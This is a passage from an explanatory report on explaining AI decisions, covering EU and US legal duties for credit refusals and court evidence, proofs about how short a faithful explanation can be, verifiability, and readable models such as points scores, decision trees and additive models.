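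The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, which is a problem for any justification that a company writes without checking what its model did. Customers still have no easy way to test faithfulness, but a court or regulator may be better able to. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that a company claiming the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or supervisory authority for assessment. A company may therefore need to keep a deeper explanation on file than the one it sends to customers.

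This GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. A decision signed by a human can still be covered, because the Court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, has a lower threshold and applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. If the consumer asks, the lender must clearly explain the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their own view and ask for a review.

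The EU's AI Act adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that score people's credit. Under Article 13, the supplier must make the system transparent enough for the organization using it to interpret its output and use it properly. In credit scoring, the supplier owes this duty to the bank, not to the applicant. Under Article 86, the organization using the system must give an adversely affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These explanations don't necessarily have to state how much each input contributed.

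Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive displaces it for credit scoring. Article 86 could matter more for other high-risk uses, such as decisions about jobs or public benefits.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems, including Article 13, are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so a lawyer who wants to rely on it before December 2027 should check the amended text for its starting date.

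### What US law requires after a credit refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender can't just state that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary on the rule says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

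This is the shallowest depth of explanation, which covers only the inputs that mattered. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is an acceptable reason. The lender also doesn't have to say what would have changed the outcome.

The commentary also describes two ways a lender can pick the reasons from a scoring system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just qualified. Both are simple feature-contribution methods, but their baselines differ, so they can produce different reasons for the same refusal. Suppose an applicant earns 10 points for income and 10 for employment. If all applicants average 25 and 20 on these factors, income is the main reason. If those who only just qualified average 15 and 18, employment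 is the main reason. A lawyer who wants to compare two refusals should ask which baseline the lender used.

### Explanations in court

When a party in a US federal case offers an AI output as evidence, the judge has to decide whether it is reliable enough to admit. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. Stone's *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence* describes a proposed rule that would apply the same standard to machine output offered without an expert.

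The proposal has stalled. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence. The American Bar Association also called the new rule redundant. In May, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action for now and promised further study. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported in August that the committee planned a small fall conference on the draft. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version of the rule is more than three years from taking effect.

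Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a machine's output by describing the process and showing that it produces accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that the rule confuses authenticity with reliability, and what might happen if the committee abolished it.

None of these rules specifies how deep an explanation must be. A party might establish reliability with test results from similar cases, without explaining the individual prediction. However, an opponent who knows which inputs mattered can look for a wrong one and use it to challenge the claim that the method was reliably applied to this case. Williams advises litigators to prepare both validation and explainability materials.

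In other cases, the lawsuit is about the AI system itself. In *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) examined 31 US lawsuits and reported harms involving AI in health care. None included a claim against a physician for a decision made with an AI tool, although the physicians in their interview study worried about that risk. Most of the lawsuits challenged state agencies that had cut benefits or insurers that had denied treatment. Some insurers had relied on a prediction of how long an elderly patient would take to recover, even when the patient's physician said recovery would take much longer.

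Many of these were class actions, in which lawyers have to show that the same fault affected many people. Like a hospital's safety officer, these lawyers need an explanation of the whole model or of its outputs for a large group, but they have to get it from an organization with little reason to help them. Mansi and Riedl recommend designing explanation tools with patients and their lawyers, since tools made for physicians won't reach the people bringing these cases.

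### One refused loan, three explanations

In this invented example, a bank's model estimates the risk that an applicant will fail to repay a loan. The bank refuses any application with a risk of 12% or more, and this applicant's risk is 14%. The model is simple enough that each factor's contribution is also how much the estimated risk would fall without that factor.

The feature list starts from 5%, the output for a typical applicant. It adds 5 points for monthly debt payments of €1,125, 4 for the applicant's postcode and 2 for only eight months in the current job. It subtracts 2 for a record with no missed payments.

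The counterfactual reads: "If your monthly debt payments had been €750, the estimated risk would have been 9% and we would have approved the loan."

The legal justification reads: "A lender must assess whether you can afford to repay. Your debt payments take up 45% of your monthly income of €2,500. Our lending policy sets a limit of 40%, so we can't offer you this loan."

All the statements about the applicant are true, but the 40% limit did not decide the case. Someone with the same income, debts and work history but a typical postcode would have had a risk of 10%, and the bank would have approved the loan despite the limit. If the postcode closely tracks ethnic origin, both the justification and the counterfactual hide possible evidence of unlawful discrimination, even though the counterfactual describes the model correctly.

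The table shows how far each explanation would satisfy the duties owed to an applicant. The last row covers the same refusal as if it had happened in the United States.

| Duty | Feature list | Counterfactual | Legal justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Probably, if the bank adds in plain words how it combined the factors and applied the 12% limit | Possibly enough by itself | No, because it describes a procedure that the bank didn't apply |
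| Consumer Credit Directive | In part; the bank must also explain the risks of the processing | In part; it shows one effect on the decision but little of the logic | No, because it leaves out the automated processing |
| AI Act, Article 86, if it applied | In part; it gives the main elements but not the system's role | No, because it gives only one element | No, because it leaves out the model and the postcode |
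| US credit refusal | Yes, and the bank could leave out the numbers | No, because it leaves out other principal reasons | No, because the 40% limit was not an actual reason |

None of the three would satisfy Article 13, because the bank needs instructions for interpreting the model's output in general. No single one would show a US court that the model is reliable.

Legal experts had a similar reaction to real explanations of a refused loan. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) collected nine questionnaires and held six interviews with GDPR specialists. They generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. A small majority of those who saw counterfactuals thought a customer could use them to contest the decision, but they considered them inadequate for checking whether it was lawful and fair. One thought the counterfactual would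 be "great to make a customer happy" but would not help in assessing discrimination. The study is small and came out just before the Court's ruling, so the specialists could not consider the Court's suggestion that a counterfactual might be enough.

The applicant's lawyer should ask for the feature list and for the bank's decisions on other applicants whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income. If the bank approved many of those applicants, the stated policy can't explain this refusal, and the bank will have to defend its use of the postcode.

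## Judging how deep a faithful explanation can go

Some models may have no complete rule short enough for a person to read. A deep explanation has to be short, use quantities the expert can name or measure, and make claims the expert can check. A model can meet one condition and fail the others, so the team should judge each separately before choosing a method.

### Length

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that four things can't all be true at once:

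- The environment is complex, meaning that the correct outputs depend on the inputs in a complicated way.
- The model performs well.
- People can interpret the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful to the model.

Suzuki and Wang don't define what makes an explanation interpretable. They rely on the fact that nobody can take in an extremely long one, so they only have to prove that no short explanation exists. Apart from a logarithmic term and a constant, their inequality is:

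E[−log₂ *Q*(*y* | *x*)] + E[*B*] ≥ E[*C*(*y* | *x*)]

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the correct output, and E means the average over cases.

- *Q*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gave to the correct output. Its negative logarithm measures the model's surprise in bits, which is 0 if the model was certain of the correct output, 1 if it gave it 50%, and 6.6 if it gave it 1%. The average is the expected log perplexity, a common score for language models, and lower is better.
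- *B* is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation. A fixed program must be able to work out from it, to any precision, the probability that the model gives to every possible output.
- *C*(*y* | *x*) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces *y* when given *x*. A million alternating 0s and 1s have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million bits.

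In words, the model's average surprise plus the length of the explanation must be at least the average complexity of the correct outputs.

To see why, suppose someone has a completely faithful explanation. A program can use it to recover the model's probabilities and assign a code to every possible output, with shorter codes for more likely outputs. An output with a probability of one in eight gets a code of about three bits. The explanation, the code for the correct output and a fixed decoder together form a program that produces that output. The shortest such program can't be longer than this one, so if the outputs are complex, either the codes are long, which means the model predicts badly, or the explanation is long.

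The inequality sets almost no limit for a single yes-or-no answer, since a tiny program can print "yes". The limit becomes significant for long outputs, such as a legal memo, and for long lists of cases. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the correct answers to a million yes-or-no cases is 900,000 bits long. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 80% every time, its surprise is 0.32 bits per case, or 322,000 bits in total. A completely faithful explanation of that model needs at least the difference, about 578,000 bits. That is 83,000 characters, or 75 minutes of reading at the 238 words a minute that Suzuki and Wang use.

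However, much of the complexity in medical outcomes may be chance. If the million answers were coin tosses, even the best possible model would have a surprise of a million bits, and "every case is 50-50" would completely explain that model. The inequality requires a long explanation only when the outcomes follow a complicated pattern that the model has learned.

Nobody can calculate how complicated that pattern is for a real task, because no general method finds the shortest program. Suzuki and Wang accept this and treat it as a hypothesis that no short program can produce good text. They point out that text generation didn't work well until large language models arrived. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness in most applications, which is sensible advice for systems that generate text or images. But a hospital with a 20-input risk score may not have to give it up, since simple models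 are often as accurate as complex ones on such tasks, for reasons the next section explains.

### How wrong a simpler explanation must be

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler model that stands in for the original, and proves that the explanation must give a different output for at least one input. If the two always agreed, the explanation would describe the original model in less space than its shortest possible description, which is impossible.

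Rao's general lower bound doesn't show how often a simple explanation disagrees with the model. It applies to the worst case, and it equals the smallest possible difference between two outputs. If a model reports risk in whole percentage points, the bound guarantees only that the explanation is off by at least one point for at least one patient. The explanation could be wrong for one patient in a million or for every second patient.

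Most rules have no faithful description much shorter than a full table of their answers. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer from 20 yes-or-no inputs has to cover 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations, and an arbitrary rule can give either answer for each one. Writing it down therefore takes about a million bits, one for each row of the table, and reading the table at one row per second would take 12 days. A cleverer notation won't help much, because there are far fewer short descriptions than rules. Fewer than one in a thousand of these rules has a description that saves more than 10 bits.

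Now suppose the rule is a weighted sum, which adds up the weights of the inputs that are "yes" and compares the total with a threshold. Twenty weights of 8 bits each take 160 bits, plus a few for the threshold, so the whole rule fits on an index card. Both rules have the same inputs and the same kind of output, but only the weighted sum has a pattern that lets someone work out a row without looking it up.

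Rao's proof shows that, for nearly all arbitrary rules, any explanation shorter than about 189,000 bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. That limit is still far more than anyone would read on a ward. Rao claims the same for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, which is too strong. An explanation could list 60% of the answers, in about 630,000 bits, and give "yes" for the rest, and it would be wrong on only about 20% of the inputs.

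A model that predicts well for new patients can't have learned an arbitrary rule. Records of 100,000 patients would cover less than a tenth of the million combinations, and under an arbitrary rule, knowing the outcomes for those combinations wouldn't help predict the rest. The model must have found some pattern, although a full description of it may still be too long to read.

The size of a model's file doesn't determine how deep a faithful explanation can go. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a person reading without a break would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so a language model with a billion 16-bit numbers would take about four years to read. But a network of that size could, in principle, have learned only a weighted sum of 20 inputs. The only way to find out is to look for a short rule and measure how often it disagrees with the model.

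### What a short explanation can still do

The statement "without the antibiotic order, the output would have been 27%" is short and exactly true of the sepsis model. It doesn't conflict with either proof, because it describes one change for one patient rather than replacing the model. The limits on length apply only to the complete rule, so a short explanation can still be true about which inputs mattered, what would have changed the output, and which intermediate findings the model used.

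Under Suzuki and Wang's definition, "the output is 45%" is a completely faithful explanation for a single patient, because it specifies the model's output exactly. But it gives the physician no reason for the figure, so an explanation can be completely faithful for one case without being deep.

The team can also limit the explanation to some of the model's cases. Rao proves that the best explanation of a given length is never worse for a limited group of similar cases than for all cases together. A model that behaves in a complicated way across a whole hospital may follow a short rule on the surgical ward. Rao also argues that the explanation needs to grow only very slowly as the group gets wider. The proof supports this only for groups so narrow that one number is close enough for everyone in them, because it doesn't count the length of the separate values a wider group would need.

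A simple approximation of a complex model has to be wrong somewhere, so it matters how much error people can tolerate. In an experiment reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants saw explanations of an AI that sorted items into two classes, and then had to describe the feature it used. Fourteen succeeded when the explanations were 100% correct, 17 at 85%, 4 at 70% and 2 at 55%. These results suggest that a slightly wrong explanation can still inform people, but that the benefit can disappear quickly as errors increase. The numbers are small and come from one artificial task, so they don't establish a safe level of error for a hospital.

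### Vocabulary

How long an explanation needs to be depends partly on what the reader already knows. A physician can infer a great deal from the four words "The wound is infected." In Suzuki and Wang's proof, the program that interprets the explanation represents this background knowledge, and its length is included in the constant. An explanation can therefore be much shorter when it uses the expert's own concepts, but only if the model's quantities correspond to them.

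The sepsis model multiplies a 75% chance of infection by a 60% chance of organ damage to get 45%. Another model could calculate the sum of these two numbers, 1.35, and their difference, 0.15, then square both, subtract, and divide by four: (1.8225 − 0.0225) / 4 = 0.45. The two models give the same output for every patient, and their rules are about equally short. But a physician who finds a clean wound has a reason to dispute the first model's 75% and no direct way to dispute the second model's 1.35, because that sum doesn't correspond to anything in medicine.

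A name can also be misleading. The model's "infection estimate" rises by 30 points when a colleague orders antibiotics, so it is partly an estimate of what the colleague thinks. The hospital can check whether the estimate is calibrated against confirmed infections. If it is far too high, the quantity needs another name.

Some professional concepts cannot be measured or checked against a record. An engineer can measure the wear on a bearing, and a lawyer can find out from the file whether the employer held a hearing, but whether the employer's procedure was "fair" is a matter of argument. If a model outputs "unfair procedure: 80%" as an intermediate finding, two lawyers can fully understand it and still disagree about whether it is right.

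*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines a claim about a model as verifiable when there is a method for checking whether it is true that the audience accepts as adequate. To check the claim that the output never falls when lactate rises, a mathematician might want a proof, while a physician might prefer to change the lactate value on a test screen and watch the output. The team therefore has to choose both the wording and the method of checking for a particular profession.

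### Checking

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only as far as they let people verify the AI's answer. They focus on complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. The AI predicts whether there is a way through, and its explanation is a line drawn from the entrance to the exit. A person can check the answer by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall. Without the line, they would have to solve the maze, trust the AI or ignore it. Fok and Weld compare this to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, there are about 206 trillion ways to color a map of 30 regions with three colors, but anyone can check whether a given coloring has matching neighbors by looking at each border once.

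The check works in only one direction, since a line through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. A small change to the question can also make the explanation much less useful. If the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest, a line to one exit doesn't show that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld suspect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would solve this, but the person would still have to trust that each line was the shortest.

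On this view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. Even if the AI found the path by guessing, the line would still prove that the path exists. A lawyer can look up a cited ruling and read what the court decided, regardless of why the AI cited it. But a faithful list of feature contributions usually gives the expert nothing to check the answer against.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* gives a more general reason why contributions can disappoint. It proves within its framework that an explanation calculated only from the inputs and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both and knows how they relate to the truth. Such explanations can help only because real people have limited time and skill. A line drawn through a maze saves them a lot of work, while a bar chart of contributions may save very little. A new blood test could help even the ideal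 reasoner, because its result wasn't in the inputs.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a study of the reasons that language models write with their answers, also found that outside information helped. Adding the results of an external fact-check made the models' errors easier to spot. Changing the style of the reasons didn't help, and the reasons from more accurate models didn't make their errors easier to spot. In most of these tests, other language models stood in for human readers.

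Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of earlier experiments:

| Did the explanation let people verify the answer? | Did people with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone? | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5 |
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but they also did so with just the prediction and a confidence score | 3 |

Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already public, which weakens the apparently perfect match as evidence. The five successes all come from mazes, trivia and other questions with a known answer, while 17 of the 21 failures used feature importance, often to predict uncertain events such as reoffending. We therefore can't use the table to separate the effect of verification from that of an easier kind of question. Only one entry covers sepsis, and feature importance didn't produce complementary performance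 there.

Any explanation is also limited when the predicted event is uncertain. If a model predicts a 45% risk of sepsis, nothing the physician learns about the patient can prove that 45% was right. The physician can only check the claims that lead to it, such as whether the patient has an infection. A later section covers trials of how well experts do this.

### Explanations that expose a faulty model

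Fok and Weld's claim is too strong if it means that an explanation is useful only if it helps verify the answer. They discuss a model that diagnoses lung cancer from scans and highlights something outside the lung. The highlight is a good reason to distrust the model's answer, even though it doesn't show whether the patient has cancer.

Suppose such a model is right on 900 of 1,000 scans, and a physician working alone is right on 800. On 100 of the scans, the heat map falls outside the lung, and the model is right on only 50 of those. The physician follows the model on the other 900 scans, where it is right on 850, and ignores it on these 100, getting 80 right. Together they are right on 930 scans, more than either alone, even though none of the explanations verified an answer.

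The result changes if the model is right just as often when the heat map looks odd. It would then get 90 of those 100 scans right, and a physician who ignored it on those scans would bring the total down to 890. Fok and Weld warn about this case, in which the answer is right but the explanation looks wrong. They also warn that models often make mistakes for believable reasons, so a normal-looking explanation doesn't guarantee a correct answer. They accept that explanations sometimes expose errors well enough to improve decisions, but think this is rare.

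The hospital can find out which situation it is in by taking past scans with known diagnoses and counting how often the model was wrong when the heat map fell outside the lung. The physician can conclude that the model relied on the wrong part of the image only if the heat map is faithful. Faithfulness therefore matters much more for exposing a faulty model than for checking a path through a maze.

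### Placing a task

A team can apply the three conditions to its own model in an afternoon or two, with one expert and a set of past cases.

1. **Length.** Give the expert the complete rule and time how long it takes to work out one case. If the rule is too long, fit the best short rule and count the new cases in which it would lead to a different decision from the model's. If there are too many, try again with only the group of cases that this expert handles.
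2. **Vocabulary.** List the quantities that the model calculates between its inputs and its output. Ask the expert to name each one and to say what would count as evidence that its value is wrong. Drop any that the expert can't name.
3. **Checking.** For each statement that is left, write down what the expert could look up, measure or inspect before the deadline. If there is nothing, use the past cases to find out whether unusual explanations go with wrong predictions.

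If the model's complete rule is too long for the expert to follow, shallower explanations may still be possible. If the rule depends on concepts the expert has no words for, the expert can still see which inputs mattered and how changing them would change the output, as long as the inputs have familiar names. If the expert can't check the explanation, the model's record on similar cases will be more useful than a deeper explanation.

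| Task | Length | Vocabulary | Checking | Deepest faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis model with four inputs | The rule fits in a small table. | Infection and organ damage are familiar terms. | The physician can examine the wound and repeat the lactate test. | The complete rule |
| Sepsis model that adds up hundreds of decision trees | Too long, unless a short rule agrees with it on one ward | The subtotals have no medical meaning. | The same examinations are possible. | Inputs that mattered and changes that would alter the output |
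| Neural network that forecasts jet engine life | Too long | The sensors have names, but the network's internal numbers don't. | An engineer can look inside the engine with a camera. | Inputs that mattered and the forecast without a suspect sensor |
| Language model that writes a legal memo | Too long, even for one memo | The memo uses legal terms, but the model's internal numbers don't. | A lawyer can read the cited rulings. | At most, which parts of the case file changed the answer |

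## Choosing a model short enough to read

If a model's complete rule fits on a page, the hospital can show the expert the rule itself. The explanation is then faithful as long as the screen shows the same rule that the computer runs. Points-based scores, short decision trees and additive models can all be short enough for this.

### Points scores

A points score gives whole-number points for each finding and converts the total into a risk. Suppose a ward uses this invented score for sepsis:

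| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Lactate above 2 mmol/L | 2 |
| New confusion | 2 |
| Temperature above 38 °C | 1 |
| 22 or more breaths a minute | 1 |

The conversion is log-odds = points − 4. The odds of sepsis are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that the patient doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A patient with raised lactate and a fever has 3 points, so the log-odds are −1, the odds are e^(−1) or 0.37, and the risk is 0.37 / 1.37, or 27%. Staff can read the result off a card:

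| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

Suppose the blood sample waited too long before analysis, which can raise the lactate reading. Without the 2 points for raised lactate, the risk is 5%, below the hospital's 10% threshold for ordering tests, so the physician has a good reason to repeat the lactate measurement before ordering them. The physician can also question whether raised lactate deserves 2 points, or whether 4 is the right constant. That constant sets the risk for a patient with no findings at 2%, which may be too low for a ward with sicker patients.

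Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but its effect on the risk depends on the other findings. Raised lactate increases the risk from 2% to 12% in a patient with no other findings, and from 50% to 88% in a patient with all the others.

Developers traditionally fit a score like this with logistic regression, which finds the input weights that best match past outcomes, and then round the weights to whole numbers. Rounding can make the score less accurate, since a weight of 0.6 becomes 1 and a weight of 0.4 becomes 0, which drops that input. Newer methods search directly for the whole-number weights that predict best.

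### Short decision trees

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. Each branch ends in a leaf, which holds a prediction. A tree six questions deep can have 64 leaves, but an engineer checking one pump answers at most six questions.

The standard way to grow a decision tree is greedy. The program picks the best first question, then the best next question on each branch, and never revises an earlier choice. This can miss a good tree. Suppose a valve is faulty whenever exactly one of two pressure readings is high. A tree that checks both readings is always right, but a greedy program may not find it because neither reading predicts anything by itself.

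*Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) describes a compromise that tries all combinations of questions near the top of the tree and grows the rest greedily, because greedy choices lose less accuracy near the leaves. The method also adds a penalty for each leaf. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it corrects more than 1% of the training cases.

### Additive models

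The points score above treats a lactate of 2.1 the same as one of 9. An additive model avoids this by giving each input its own curve. To make a prediction, it reads one value off each curve, adds them to a baseline and converts the total from log-odds to a probability, as the points score does. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted an additive model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die.

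They built the curves from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. Repeating this on 100 random resamples of the training data let them average the results and estimate how uncertain each part of a curve was. Some inputs matter only in combination, so the program ranked all 1,035 pairs of inputs by how much of the remaining error they explained, and kept 10. The finished model had 56 terms, 46 for single inputs and 10 for pairs. Physicians see the pair terms as heat maps.

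The age curve contributes about −0.25 below age 50 and about +0.35 at 85 and older. For an otherwise average patient with a baseline risk of 10%, this gives a risk of about 8% in the younger group and 14% in the older one.

The curves also exposed problems in the data. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because the records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered 0, meaning normal, for any rate in that range. Many patients also had a zero for a blood test of kidney function. The model gave them a lower risk, probably because doctors hadn't ordered the test for people who looked healthy. The test value partly reflected a clinician's opinion, as the antibiotic order did in the sepsis model.

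### The pneumonia model and asthma

Caruana and colleagues returned to a problem from the mid-1990s. Researchers then wanted to predict which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed and which could safely recover at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a simpler system that learned readable rules from the data had found the misleading asthma pattern that Samek and colleagues describe. Patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care.

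Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 15% would die at home. A model fitted to the records predicts 5%, which is accurate as long as patients get intensive care. If the hospital judges 5% to be safe and sends them home instead, 100 more of every 1,000 asthma patients would die.

The researchers knew several ways to correct a neural network's treatment of asthma, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, and a network might have learned to associate pregnancy with a lower risk from pneumonia. The researchers chose logistic regression because they could find the weight for asthma and change it.

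The 2015 additive model learned the same pattern about asthma. It also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause and suggested investigating the curves, then deleting or redrawing them if necessary. The model was slightly more accurate than the alternatives they tried, with an AUROC of 0.857 compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression.

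Experts are more likely to notice a curve that slopes the wrong way than one that slopes the right way but is much too shallow. Extra care for some very sick patients could produce the shallow kind.

Deleting a curve may not remove the pattern either, because other inputs can carry the same information. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained an additive model to identify people who had had a heart attack. With the same threshold for everyone, it found a larger share of these men than of these women, by an average of 12.8 percentage points. Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of 4.3 points. Editing those terms and adding a separate adjustment for each sex reduced it to 1.0. However, setting separate thresholds for men and women reduced it to 1.3 points,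 and to 1.1 with a boosted-tree model, which is too complex to read. The readable model helped the researchers see how sex entered the predictions, but they didn't need it to narrow the gap.

### Rudin's argument and the Rashomon set

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice should build readable models instead of explaining unreadable ones. Rudin thinks that adding explanations to unreadable models is likely to prolong bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, states as a principle that high-stakes decisions should use an interpretable model if possible.

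If an unreadable model would catch more cases of sepsis than a readable one, choosing the readable one could lead to more deaths. Rudin argues that this conflict rarely arises for noisy data in tables. The reason involves the Rashomon set, the collection of all models that predict about equally well on a given dataset. The statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect in 2001, after noticing that very different models often had nearly the same error.

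Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that if there are many good models, some of them are probably simple. Suppose the best curve relating age to risk has many small bumps, and any curve that stays within one percentage point of it predicts almost as well. If the bumps are smaller than one point, a smooth curve can stay within that distance and predict almost as well.

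A simple model is more likely to do about as well as a complex one when the data are noisy, meaning that two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) and Rudin's later account of it, a complex model fitted to noisy records also fits chance patterns that don't recur in new patients. Developers respond by restricting themselves to simpler models, and a larger share of those are about equally good.

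The argument is much weaker for raw images and free text. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so there is little noise, and a complex network can keep gaining accuracy from finer patterns. Simple models can still do well when noise is low. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that almost any method does well on a standard set of handwritten digits. But even a simple model of an image may be unreadable, because the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a radiologist. Concept-based image models, covered in a later section, are meant to solve this.

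All of this is consistent with the proof that a short explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because a readable model doesn't have to agree with the complex one. Suppose each is right about 800 of 1,000 patients, and they are both wrong about the same 100. Each is then wrong about another 100 that the other gets right, so they disagree on 200 patients. The simple model predicts just as accurately as the complex one, even though it would be wrong 20% of the time if used to explain the complex model.

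A large Rashomon set also gives the team a choice of models. Rudin reports that programs can now list all the good short trees for a dataset. A hospital could search such a list for a sepsis model that doesn't use antibiotic orders. But two equally accurate trees may rely on different inputs and suggest different causes, so anyone hoping to learn about the disease from one tree could be misled.

A readable model can also help engineers find errors in the data. Starting in 2007, Rudin's team predicted fires and explosions in New York City manholes, using repair tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Because the power engineers could follow the logistic regression models, they could point out errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions.

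### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

The largest current comparison is less favorable to readable models than Rudin's argument suggests. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept the 51 that best represented real prediction tasks on tables. It rates methods with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means an expected 10 wins for every loss. *TabAbax* (2026) gives the standings of 99 methods in November 2026. The last column below shows how much the error would fall, on average, if the best method for each dataset replaced the method in that row.

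| Method | Elo | Possible error reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, the top-rated method | 1957 | 4% |
| CatBoost, which adds up many decision trees | 1400 | 17% |
| Explainable boosting machine, an additive model with pairs | 1254 | 21% |
| Linear model, with one weight per input | 988 | 34% |

By these ratings, CatBoost would beat the additive model in about 70% of comparisons and Kumo-Tabular would beat it in about 98%. The size of the gap matters more than the number of wins. If the additive model had an AUROC of 0.80, closing 21% of the gap to a perfect 1.0 would raise the AUROC to about 0.84, a difference large enough that a hospital should care. The ratings also slightly overstate the performance of the readable methods, because they are based on combinations of many fitted versions, which are harder to read than a single model.

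The leaders are mostly tabular foundation models, neural networks that developers train in advance on many tables and then apply to a new one. Most are newer than the evidence Rudin relied on. On tasks that predict a number, such as remaining engine life, the additive model's error could be reduced by 16% and Kumo-Tabular's by less than 1%. Yet on a different collection of such tasks, *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) found that the additive model outperformed XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree method.

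On some medical tasks the gap almost vanishes. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten methods on survey data from 442,067 Americans:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| TabICL, a foundation model | 0.8440 |
| CatBoost | 0.8439 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8430 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8405 |

The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. Earlier studies of this survey had reported an AUROC of about 0.89, but their inputs included a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, both of which often follow a heart attack. Removing these two inputs lowered every model's AUROC by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models. The test used older foundation models that now rank well below the leaders, so a current one might do better.

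A team therefore has to measure the gap between a readable model and a current complex one on its own records, and it should try more than one kind of readable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Additive models were among the best at predicting numbers, but for yes-or-no outcomes no method was consistently ahead, and the characteristics of a dataset didn't predict which would perform best.

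### When people can read the model but still miss its mistakes

A model of a readable type can still be too long to read. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms. They could show the six terms that added most to one patient's risk, but nobody could review all the curves. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, raises a similar problem with the heat maps for pairs of inputs, which are often too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know. Koike restricted each pair to a simple hill shape, and the resulting models were nearly as accurate as the irregular versions on six datasets.

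A short rule can also depend on an input that nobody can explain. Suppose the sepsis score gave 2 points when a neural network reported pneumonia on a chest X-ray. The physician could see that those points raised the predicted risk from 5% to 27%, but not why the network reported pneumonia. The physician could check the points only by examining the X-ray.

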